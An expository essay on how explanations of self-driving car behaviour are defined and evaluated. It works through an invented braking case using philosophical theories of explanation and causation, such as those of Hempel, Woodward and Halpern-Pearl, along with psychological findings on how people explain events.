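# What counts as an explanation in autonomous driving, and how the definition shapes evaluation

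## Driving systems and the questions people ask of them

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to work out how the car should steer, accelerate and brake. Explainable autonomous driving is research that aims to give people reasons for what such a car does. Its products include sentences on a passenger's screen, heat maps that mark the parts of a camera image that most affected a steering command, and logs for engineers and accident investigators.

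Nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation it may meet. The survey *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats explanations as a fallback for situations that testing can't cover. Another survey, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), adds that the public may not accept these cars unless someone can explain what they do.

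In this research, "explanation" can mean a true account of what made the car brake, a sentence that readers find sensible, a text that helps a passenger, or evidence in a dispute over fault. Studies that use different meanings measure different things, and they can reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence describing the same car.

### Three kinds of driving system

Every self-driving car has a driving policy, the part of the system that turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. The planned path, or trajectory, is a list of positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. Engineers build driving policies in three main ways, and each leaves a different record for explaining a manoeuvre afterwards.

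The oldest design is the modular pipeline, which splits driving among separate programs. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data. A prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will go, a planning module picks a trajectory, and a control module converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Zablocki and colleagues recount that Stanley used this design. In 2005, Stanley became the first autonomous vehicle to finish the desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Boss used the same design and won DARPA's urban contest two years later by driving 97 km on streets with other vehicles.

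Each stage of a driving pipeline produces readable output: the detected objects, their predicted movements and the chosen path. If engineers wrote the planner as explicit rules, the steps it took to choose the path can be recorded too. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based planners in simulation and saved the active constraints, relevant road users, candidate trajectories, safety checks, scores and final choice. One planner keeps to the lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead, based on the gap and the closing speed. Another generates candidate trajectories, discards those that fail its checks and chooses the highest-scoring of the rest. For both planners, the record contains the steps that determined the path.

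Even this record is not yet an explanation, because it mixes facts about driving with loop counters and temporary buffers, and somebody has to decide what to keep. Gao and colleagues kept the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. The planner's record also begins only after perception, which usually relies on a neural network. If that network labels a shadow as a person, the record will contain a person and a sensible decision to brake, but nothing about how the mistake arose.

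An end-to-end system avoids the hand-overs by using one neural network to turn camera images into steering and speed commands, or a trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a vision-action model. Engineers can train it to copy recordings of human drivers, or by trial and error in simulation. How it responds to parked trucks or brake lights depends on numerical weights it acquired in training, rather than on rules that someone wrote.

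The record here is the input, the output and the activations, which are the numbers the network computed in between. An engineer who saves all of it can retrace every step of the calculation, but no entry carries a label such as "pedestrian" or "give way". Researchers therefore have to construct an explanation afterwards, for instance by working out which pixels most influenced the steering command. Some end-to-end designs do keep recognisable stages inside the single network, as Gao and colleagues note, and these stages give researchers more to inspect.

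A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single model that takes in camera images, can write text about the scene, and outputs a trajectory or controls. Its builders start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and add a component that turns the model's internal state into motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's first open VLA, treats camera images, the car's recent motion, a passage of reasoning, and the trajectory as one sequence, in which each part depends on all the parts before it. Its successor, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), outputs 64 positions, one for each tenth of a second up to 6.4 seconds ahead, and can also write out its reasoning or answer questions about the scene.

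A VLA's reasoning trace is the text it writes about the scene and its decision, before or alongside the trajectory. It looks more like an explanation than anything a pipeline or a plain end-to-end network produces. In *LLM Info*, a fact sheet on the Alpamayo models, NVIDIA claims that the trace makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". This claim calls for caution because the component that produces the trajectory also uses the images and the car's recent motion, so it could produce much the same trajectory whatever the text was. Tests from 2026 also disagree about how much the text affects the trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning of four driving VLAs was only weakly coupled to their trajectories, while *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its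 Reasoning?* (2026) holds that editing the trace does change the trajectory in the Alpamayo planners.

The other reason is that the published Alpamayo models run in data centres, and developers use them to train smaller models for the vehicle. A trace from a published model is therefore not a record of the smaller model running in the vehicle.

In some other systems, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system VLAs, a vision-language model supplies guidance and a separate planner works out the path. An explanation of the car's behavior could draw on the model's text, the planner's record, or both, and the two may disagree.

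### Who asks, and what they want to know

An explainee is a person who receives an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues sort explainees into three groups: end-users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers.

End-users are passengers, drivers who may have to take over, and the pedestrians and cyclists around the car. A passenger's typical question is "Why did the car brake just now?" The answer has to be short because, as Zablocki and colleagues point out, users will not spend long on it. It can also affect whether a driver who is able to take over decides to do so.

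Engineers have more time and have the logs, so they can run the same few seconds through the software repeatedly. They study a single braking event mostly to learn about future events like it. A typical question, given in NVIDIA's guide for developers who use its newest model, is whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. Engineers can use a good answer to decide which part to change.

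Regulators, investigators and insurers ask about events they took no part in. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a case described by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. An investigator would ask what the car had detected and which rules and signs it acted on. Zablocki and colleagues expect legal institutions to want exhaustive and precise explanations after the event, and a lawsuit may extend to source code and training data.

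Questions also differ in form. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish between "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?", "what would you do if Z?" and "what are you doing?" A passenger who asks why the car did not drive on and an engineer who asks what it would do on an empty street may be asking about the same second of driving, but one sentence will rarely answer both.

### One braking event and four explanations

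In an invented case, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a city street. A truck parked just before the crossing blocks the view of the pavement behind it. Another car ahead has its brake lights on. The self-driving car slows sharply beside the truck, but no pedestrian appears.

Afterwards engineers run the recorded sensor data through the driving policy again, and each time they change one factor and hold the others fixed. Such a change is an intervention. The results, which are part of the invention, are these:

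| Input to the driving policy | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Truck present, brake lights on | Slows sharply |
| Truck removed, brake lights on | Slows just as sharply |
| Truck present, brake lights removed | Keeps its speed |

The two interventions show that the truck was neither necessary nor sufficient to make the car slow. The car slowed without the truck, and it did not slow when the truck was there but the brake lights were gone. Such tests need only the input and the output, so engineers can run them on any of the three kinds of system. Manalu and colleagues ran them on real driving VLAs by editing the camera frames to erase the object mentioned in a model's reasoning.

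Now suppose that four people, or four pieces of software, explain why the car slowed:

- (A) "A truck hid the crossing."
- (B) "The car ahead showed brake lights."
- (C) "To be able to stop if someone stepped out."
- (D) "Without the truck it would have kept its speed."

For an explainee who wants the truth about the system, B is the best of these because it names the factor whose removal changed the outcome. The second row of the table contradicts D. A is harder to dismiss because the truck did hide the crossing, but it answers "why did the car slow?" with something that made no difference. C names a purpose, which neither intervention tests directly. But if the car had slowed to guard against someone behind the truck, it should have slowed less once the truck was gone and the view was clear, and it did not.

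Ranking the explanations by how much sense they make changes the order. Careful drivers slow down for a crossing they cannot see so that they can stop. Most people who watched a video of the event would probably accept A or C. The video would not show them that A was wrong, and anyone who accepted A would find D a natural way to make the same point.

Researchers call these two standards faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the system's output, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes language, stress that either can occur without the other. Their example is a program that writes a justification after another program has made a decision. Because it is trained on justifications that people wrote,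 it learns to produce text that people find convincing, but that text may not match how the decision was made. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar gap in driving, where plausible explanations may connect only loosely to what the car does.

In the braking case, A is plausible but unfaithful, while B is faithful and plausible enough. A printout of every activation in an end-to-end network would also be faithful, but it would not convince anyone.

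Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the computation itself leaves something out. B, for example, omits the distance to the car ahead, the car's own speed and everything else the engineers held fixed.

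An explanation can be useful without reflecting how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions because of it.

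The passenger in the braking case has a similar problem in reverse. C is reassuring because it presents the jolt as caution, but it also implies that the car allows for people it cannot see. The last row of the table suggests otherwise, since the car went past the truck and up to the crossing without slowing when there were no brake lights in front of it. A passenger who believed C would relax in a situation that calls for attention. If usefulness means calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, then B serves the passenger better, though it is less comforting. B is plainly more useful to the engineer too, since it leads to the question of why a hidden crossing had no effect.

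Accountability requires more than any of the four can supply. Omeiza and colleagues cite a definition of it as the ability to determine whether a decision met the required standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. Suppose a driver behind had run into the braking car. B gives the cause of the braking, but an investigator would also need to know how far away the car ahead was, when its lights came on, how hard the self-driving car braked, and what the traffic rules required at that distance. A would also matter, as a fact about the street that a careful driver should have taken into account, but it would be dangerous to accept it as the car's reason. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. An investigator who accepted A from the car's screen would conclude that the car had allowed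 for the hidden crossing, and would miss the one defect the event revealed.

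## What philosophers mean by an explanation

The engineers in the braking case removed the brake lights, saw that the car kept its speed, and preferred explanation B. Their preference took a side in an old dispute among philosophers about what it means to explain an event. Some say it means deriving the event from laws, others say it means describing what caused it, and others say it means answering a question someone has asked about it. How good each of explanations A to D is depends on which view one takes.

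### Deriving an event from laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose name means deduction from laws. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives one of the model's classic statements. It divides an explanation into a sentence that describes the event and a set of sentences that account for it. The sentences in that set state particular conditions, such as a thermometer being in hot water, and general laws, such as how much glass and mercury expand when heated. Together they imply that the mercury first drops, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and then rises.

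Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

1. The description of the event must follow logically from the conditions and laws.
2. The derivation must need at least one general law.
3. Experiment or observation must be able to test the conditions and laws, at least in principle.
4. The conditions and laws must be true.

On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, anyone who had known in time the conditions and laws that explain an event could have predicted it. They give the example of explaining that a car turned over "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone, so they call the explanation incomplete.

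A to D are all incomplete in this sense, but an engineer can try to complete them by adding the missing law. For B, the law might be "this car slows sharply whenever a car close ahead shows brake lights", which fits all the engineers' runs. A would need "this car slows sharply whenever a truck hides a crossing", but the run without brake lights contradicts that. D would need a law that the car slows only when the truck is present, and the run without the truck contradicts it.

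C is a teleological explanation, which explains an action by its goal or purpose. Hempel and Oppenheim accept such explanations if the goal is translated into a desire for the goal and a belief about how to reach it, both of which exist before the action. The translation is needed because the goal lies in the future and may never be reached, so it cannot produce the action. A driving policy might have something similar, such as a penalty in the planner on any speed too high to stop for a hidden pedestrian. But the truck alone would have made a planner with an effective penalty of that kind slow down. Hempel and Oppenheim also warn that purposes give people a sense of understanding merely because purposes are familiar, and that this feeling is not evidence that an explanation is sound.

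Critics soon found derivations that meet all four conditions but explain nothing. In the best-known example, a flagpole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan *θ* when the sun is at angle *θ* above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But the same equation gives *h* = *s* tan *θ*, so anyone can derive the height from the shadow, and no one thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 10 metres long. Similarly, in the braking case, the car slowed only when the brake lights of the car in front were on, so an engineer could derive that the lights were on from the fact that the car slowed, even though the slowing doesn't explain why they were on.

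Irrelevant details cause another problem, and they allow A to count as an explanation again. "This car slows sharply whenever a truck hides a crossing and the car ahead shows brake lights" is true of every run. Combined with the facts about the truck and the lights, it implies that the car slowed, although the truck had no effect on the slowing. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with a man who takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant.

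The model can also be too strict. Philip Kitcher recounts the case of a mayor who contracts paresis, a disease that develops only in people with long-standing syphilis, and only in a few of them. The mayor's syphilis seems to explain his paresis, yet nobody could have derived the paresis from it.

### Following the causes

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon gave up the idea that an explanation is an argument. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, he calls it untenable to accept only deductive explanations when physics suggests that some events happen by chance. He held that explaining an event means showing how causal processes and their interactions produced it. A process is causal if it can carry a mark. If someone scratches a moving car, the scratch travels with it. A lamp post distorts the car's shadow only while the shadow passes over it, so the shadow is not a causal process.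 Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

This deals with the flagpole, since light travels past the pole to the ground and nothing travels from the shadow to the pole, but it is less helpful with the braking. Light from the brake lights struck the camera, and electrical signals ran from the camera through the computer to the brakes, so B describes the start of a real causal process. But light reflected from the truck struck the same camera and entered the same computation. Tracing the signals connects both objects to the brakes without showing which of them mattered. Critics make this objection with a billiard shot. A player chalks the cue, and the cue passes both momentum and a little chalk to the ball. The chalk travels with the ball, but it does not explain why the ball goes into the pocket. C names no process, and D describes a run without the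 truck, which is not what happened on the street.

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which need not be a full account of the processes. His example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each has its own causes, and the history extends back through the driver's upbringing to the birth of his grandmother. Lewis thinks people who argue over whether the tyre or the drink was "the cause" may agree on this whole history and disagree only about which part matters for their inquiry.

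The information in an explanation can be abstract. Someone who hears "We have lungs because they keep us alive" learns that whatever process produced lungs tends to produce organs that sustain life. The information can also be negative. Someone who asks why a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped dead, and hears that it was a coincidence, learns that no plot was among the causes.

B gives the simplest kind of information because it names one of the causes. If C means that the policy's design or training favoured cautious habits, it resembles the remark about lungs. That might be true of this car in general, but C mentions someone stepping out, and the car has no habit of slowing where someone might step out. D gives false information. Lewis's account would also count "the truck made no difference" as an explanation, though nobody in the case offered it. An investigator would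 learn a good deal from it because it rules out the causal history that most people would assume.

A is harder to judge on Lewis's account than it first appears, because he counts anything as a cause of an event if a chain of dependence links it to the event, step by step. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a railway example in which an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks meet again further on, so the train would have arrived either way. But its arrival depended on its progress along the right-hand track, and that progress depended on the switch. On Lewis's account, the switch therefore helped to cause the arrival, which most people would deny. The truck could likewise count as a cause of the braking if it altered numbers in the middle of a neural network and the braking depended on those numbers.

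### Explaining by intervention

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, avoids this result by building the engineers' procedure into the definition. On his interventionist account, an explanation uses a generalisation to relate the value of one variable to the value of another. The generalisation must correctly give the actual outcome when someone sets the first variable to its actual value, and a different outcome for at least one other value that someone could set. A good explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

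For Woodward, an intervention must change the chosen factor and must not affect the outcome by any other route. If erasing the truck from the camera images also blurred the brake lights, the run without the truck would not show whether the truck affected the outcome.

Woodward's account handles the earlier counterexamples correctly. Sawing the flagpole in half shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. If the man stops taking his pills, he still won't become pregnant. In the braking case, B passes and A fails. D is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. This is exactly the form Woodward wants, but D is false. To test C, the engineers would first have to find something in the system that serves as a purpose, such as the planner's penalty, and then switch it off.

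Explanations can also be more or less deep. Hitchcock and Woodward complain that philosophers have made very few systematic attempts to say what depth is. They propose that a generalisation explains more deeply when it holds under a wider range of interventions. "It slows when the lights come on" covers only one factor, which is either on or off. A rule that gave the braking force for every gap and closing speed would explain the same event more deeply.

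Woodward's account defines causation in terms of intervention, and to intervene is already to cause something, so the account doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. For anyone who tests cars, a more important practical problem is that some events have more causes than were needed to produce them.

### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose that a more cautious car drives down the same street. Its policy slows sharply for a hidden crossing and also for brake lights ahead. The engineers repeat their tests and get these results:

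| Input to the cautious car's policy | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Truck present, brake lights on | Slows sharply |
| Truck removed, brake lights on | Slows just as sharply |
| Truck present, brake lights removed | Slows just as sharply |
| Both removed | Keeps its speed |

Removing either object alone changes nothing. The last run shows that an engineer who stopped after the third would be wrong to conclude from this that neither object mattered and that A and B were both unfaithful.

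*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines cause in a way that handles such cases. It describes a situation using variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Let *T* be 1 if the truck is present, *L* be 1 if the brake lights are on, and *S* be 1 if the car slows sharply. The equation for the original car is *S* = *L*, assuming it would also keep its speed with both objects gone. The equation for the cautious car is *S* = max(*T*, *L*), so *S* is 1 if either *T* or *L* is. On the street, both *T* and *L* are 1.

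A fact is an actual cause of an event, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The fact and the event both occurred.
- **AC2.** There is some way of setting other variables under which changing the fact prevents the event. If the fact stays as it was, the event must still happen under that setting. It must also happen if only some of those variables take their new values, or if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.
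- **AC3.** No part of the fact would do by itself.

To test whether the truck in front of the cautious car is an actual cause of the slowing, we set *L* to 0. With the lights off, the car slows if the truck is there and keeps its speed if it is not, so the truck is an actual cause. Setting *T* to 0 shows in the same way that the brake lights are also an actual cause, so A and B both name causes. A still fails for the original car, because *T* does not appear in the equation for *S* and the truck therefore has no influence under any setting of the lights.

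Because the older definition lets us imagine other variables at values they did not have, it can count something as a cause when most people would not. Halpern describes an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard who has put an antidote in it anyway. The antidote would have saved the victim if there had been poison, so the older definition counts it as a cause of his survival. Halpern's revised definition allows other variables to be held only at their actual values, so the antidote is no longer a cause. For the cautious car, this means the lights must stay on when we test whether the truck is a cause. The cause is then the pair of objects rather than either one alone, and A and B each give part of it.

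Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on how the policy works internally. Suppose the cautious car's planner checks for brake lights first, and checks for hidden crossings only if it finds none. Let *H* be 1 if the planner brakes for a hidden crossing, which happens only when *T* is 1 and *L* is 0. The car slows if either *L* or *H* is 1. This planner gives the same result as before in each of the four runs. On the street, however, it detected the lights and did not check for a crossing, so *H* was 0. If *H* stays at 0 and the lights go off, the car does not slow. The lights are therefore a cause and the truck is not, under both the older and the revised definitions.

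So two cars can behave identically in every removal test, and A can still be true of only one of them. To tell them apart, the engineers would need to know what happened between the camera and the brakes, which is easier to recover from a modular pipeline than from an end-to-end network. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove one definition of cause right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

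### What the explainee already knows

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation separately from a cause, because an explanation must tell somebody something new. They start from the set of situations that the explainee considers possible, and they again set conditions:

- **EX1.** The event happened in all of those situations.
- **EX2.** Wherever the proposed explanation is true, it meets AC1 and AC2 for the event.
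- **EX3.** The explanation contains nothing superfluous.
- **EX4.** The explainee does not yet know whether the explanation is true. It holds in some of the situations and fails in others.

An investigator who understands the cautious car's policy but knows only that the car slowed can't tell whether there was a truck, brake lights, or both, so A and B are both explanations for the investigator. A passenger who saw the truck but not the lights would learn nothing from A, so only B is an explanation for her. An engineer who knows the policy and has seen the whole recording already knows why the car slowed, so neither is an explanation for her.

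Sometimes a person who needs an explanation knows the relevant facts but not the causal connection between them. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not about the effects of asbestos needs to learn what it does to the lungs. Similarly, a passenger who saw both the truck and the brake lights needs to learn which of them the car responds to.

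An explanation can also be partial. "She went to the Canary Islands" only partially explains Victoria's tan, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the chance of sunshine was 0.9, Halpern and Pearl give this partial explanation a goodness of 0.9. Similarly, "there was a car ahead" would partially explain the original car's braking, and its goodness would be the chance that the car ahead was showing its brake lights.

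The basic definition does not require an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement would be easy to add. It would not exclude A in the original case, though, because a truck really did hide the crossing. A passenger who mistook the original car for the cautious one would still be entitled to accept A. Halpern and Pearl also mention requiring that the explainee consider the actual situation possible. This does exclude A if "situation" includes how the policy works, because a passenger who thinks the car may respond only to brake lights can no longer treat the truck as a cause in every case where it is present.

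### Answering the question that somebody asked

Knowing what a listener doesn't know does not fully settle which cause to mention. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton observes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In several works, he develops the proposal that "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" The answer, called a contrastive explanation, should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. For example, if there was oxygen in the room both yesterday and today but a spark only today, the spark explains why the fire started today rather than yesterday.

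Lipton thinks a contrast is apt when the two histories are largely alike, so that the difference stands out. "Why did the car slow sharply rather than keep its speed?" is apt because the engineers have a run that differs from the real event only in the brake lights. B answers this question. "Why did it slow sharply rather than gently?" is just as reasonable, but B does not answer it, since the brake lights could have been on in either case. The answer might be the gap to the car ahead, which none of the engineers' runs varied. "Why did it slow rather than drive to the airport?" is a poor question because the two histories differ in too many ways for any one difference to answer it.

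Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact that the questioner asks about, the contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the relevance relation determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer states that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that some further fact is true. That further fact must stand in the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class.

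Van Fraassen illustrates relevance with the question of why blood circulates. "Because the heart pumps it" suits someone who wants to know what leads up to the circulation, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" suits someone who wants to know its function. Similarly, B gives a mechanistic explanation, in terms of preceding events or conditions, while C gives a teleological one. A passenger who wants to know a purpose is asking for something like C, and B would not answer her question. But C also has to be true, and the engineers' runs suggest that it is not.

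He also offers a new view of the flagpole problem, in a story about a tower whose shadow spoils a terrace. The owner says he made the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the height explains the shadow. A housemaid says the owner killed a woman he loved and swore that the shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset, so the tower had to be that high. In her version, the shadow explains the height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of an explanation depends on the context. Hempel and Oppenheim's treatment of motives suggests the reply that the owner's wish for the shadow came before the tower and determined its height.

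Kitcher and Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that almost anything could count as an explanation on van Fraassen's theory. Suppose a car's number plate ends in 7. If the relevance relation links number plates to braking, then "because its number plate ends in 7" is a direct answer to why the car slowed. Van Fraassen could limit the relation to facts that really bear on the event. But Kitcher and Salmon argue that he would then have to accept that good theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which his empiricism rules out.

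*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) defends Van Fraassen, arguing that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of context. In Van Fraassen's theory, the context includes the background theory that the people in the conversation accept, and no engineer accepts a theory in which number plates affect brakes. This reply is convincing when they know how the system works, but most passengers don't. Passengers know that careful drivers slow down at hidden crossings, and nothing in that background rules out A.

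Van Fraassen does rank answers, but the ranking also depends on the question. One fact screens off another when, given the first, the second no longer affects the probability of the event. The brake lights screen off the truck, because once they are on, the original car slows whether or not there is a truck. This counts against A if B also answers the question. But if a passenger asked only which features of the street made the car slow, B does not answer her question, so A is not ranked below it.

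### What each account asks a study to test

To follow Hempel and Oppenheim, researchers would state the rule behind each explanation and check whether the car's behaviour follows from it. They can read the rule in the code of a rule-based planner, but for a neural network they have to propose one and test it on streets they did not use to find it, since it's easy to invent a rule that fits three runs of one event.

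Under Woodward's account, researchers need to intervene on the factor that the explanation names. The example of the cautious car shows that a null result is not enough to reject an explanation, so they should also remove factors in combination. Ten objects in a scene give 1,024 combinations, so they would have to choose which ones to test. Where the order of steps inside the policy matters, as Halpern's definition implies, they would also need internal records. Tracing Salmon's causal processes requires such records too, though a signal that runs from the truck to the brakes does not prove that the truck made a difference. A study based on Lewis's account would credit explanations that correctly deny a factor's influence.

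Under Van Fraassen's account and Halpern and Pearl's definition of an explanation, researchers would have to establish what question the explainee is asking before they score any answer. They would record what contrast she had in mind, what sort of reason she wanted, and what she already knew. If they only show people a video of the braking and ask whether C is a good explanation, they leave these things unspecified, and two people who disagree about C may have answered different questions. Even if everyone agreed that C was the right sort of answer, the researchers would still need interventions to find out whether it was true of the car.

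## What psychologists mean by an explanation, and how people explain cars

Psychologists study which explanations people give, which cause they pick from the many available, and which explanations they accept from others, whereas philosophers mostly ask what makes an explanation correct. A psychologist can answer these questions about the braking case without finding out why the car slowed. The answers matter to driving research because many designers of explainable AI want a machine's explanations to resemble those people give each other.

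### Explaining as part of a conversation

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question contains an unstated contrast. Lipton holds a similar view, but Hilton uses the idea to predict how ordinary people reason. His example is the question of why the United States dropped an atom bomb on Japan in 1945. If the questioner is contrasting the bombing with a conventional victory, the usual answer cites the lives that would have been lost fighting island by island. If the contrast is with bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the Americans did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The bombing also depended on the two countries being at war, but nobody mentions this because they would have been at war in a conventional campaign too. Hilton concludes that researchers should study a question and its answer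 together.

Speakers also follow rules of conversation, which Hilton takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. What they say should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. These rules help show how explanation A misleads. "A truck hid the crossing" is true, but a passenger who has just asked why the car slowed will assume the reply is relevant and therefore hear "the car slowed because a truck hid the crossing", which is false.

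Hilton also separates explaining an event from describing a disposition. People explain an event by comparing it with cases in which it did not happen, but they infer a disposition from what many cases have in common. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. He helps almost everyone he knows, and almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, but he has hardly ever helped her before. In experiments with stories like this, participants mostly attributed the help to something about the occasion. Hilton expects that they would still call Paul helpful. Explanation C blurs this distinction. It is meant to explain one event, but it convinces people because they think of the car as cautious in general, and even a cautious car can brake for some other reason.

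The answer options can affect what researchers find. In several experiments on this subject, participants could attribute an event to a combination of factors, such as one particular person watching one particular comedian. Hilton reports that combinations made up 61% and 48% of the answers in two studies that listed them as options, but 35% and 37% in two studies where participants had to write them in. A survey about the braking that offered only "the truck" and "the brake lights" would probably undercount people who thought the car had responded to both.

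People tend to explain an event by selecting an unusual cause. *Attribution in conversational context* reports experiments that support this view over the older one, that people look for whatever regularly accompanies the event. In city traffic, a truck parked right before a crossing is less common than brake lights. Someone who selects causes this way may well choose A, although the truck made no difference.

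### What an explanation leads people to expect

*The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006), a review of the psychological evidence, reports that an explanation usually names a cause and places the event under a general pattern. Lightning explains a forest fire because lightning can start fires, and the exact time of the strike doesn't matter. The listener can then use the pattern to predict what will happen in other cases.

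Lombrozo describes an experiment by Bob Rehder that shows how strong this effect can be. Participants learned that one member of an invented category, such as a species of ant, had a certain property, and judged whether another member would have it too. Without an explanation, they relied on how similar the two were overall. When Rehder told them which feature caused the property, they almost ignored overall similarity and based their judgment on whether the second member had that feature.

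If passengers generalise in the same way, a false explanation also misleads them about later events. A passenger who accepts A will expect the car to slow at the next hidden crossing, while one who accepts B will expect it to slow for the next brake lights. Only the second expectation matches the engineers' runs.

Several other findings in Lombrozo's review suggest why people can find a good story more convincing than good evidence. When people look for the cause of an event, they overwhelmingly ask about possible mechanisms rather than which factors occur together with it. When they have to justify a claim, they tend to explain how it could be true, especially if evidence is sparse. Explaining a claim also makes it seem more probable. Participants who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters became more inclined to believe it. Someone who writes a paragraph on why a car drove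 carefully may likewise become more confident that it did.

Children accept explanations by purpose for almost anything, and will say that mountains are for climbing. Adults accept them mainly where the purpose helped to bring the thing about, as it does with tools. Lombrozo adds that the feeling of understanding that comes with such an explanation does not depend on the details of the mechanism. By the adults' standard, C requires something in the policy's design or training that makes the car slow for people it cannot see. A passenger cannot check this, and she may feel that she understands whether or not it is there.

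People overrate their understanding of mechanisms in general. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things such as zips and can openers work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, as Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*.

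Researchers disagree about why the ratings drop. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who hear "How does this work?" may instead answer the easier question of whether they could operate the device. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lower their ratings because they have found gaps in their account of the zip. The overconfidence is better established. Keil writes that people understand the world in far less detail than they think (*Folkscience*, 2003) and that laypeople's explanations are often dramatically incomplete (*Explanation and Understanding*, 2006). A passenger who says that she understands why the car braked may mean only that she knows what careful braking is for. To find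 out whether she can say what the car responds to, a researcher has to ask her to explain it.

### Reasons, causes and the intentional stance

The social psychologist Bertram Malle argues in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004) that people explain intentional acts differently from other events. For an intentional act, they usually cite reasons, the beliefs and desires in light of which someone chose to act. For unintentional behaviour, they cite causes. For example, "She braked because she thought a child might run out" gives a reason, while "She braked because her foot slipped" gives a cause.

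If a human had been driving, B would have been shorthand for a reason: she saw the lights, believed the car ahead was stopping, and wanted to avoid hitting it. For the self-driving car, the engineers' runs show only that the lights caused the slowing. C has the form of a reason, so anyone who accepts it is treating the car as something that acts on reasons.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. It means assigning beliefs and goals to the system and predicting that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who go to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside. Such explanations still hold when circumstances change. A driver who wants to get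 home will still get there if her usual road is closed, because she will take another.

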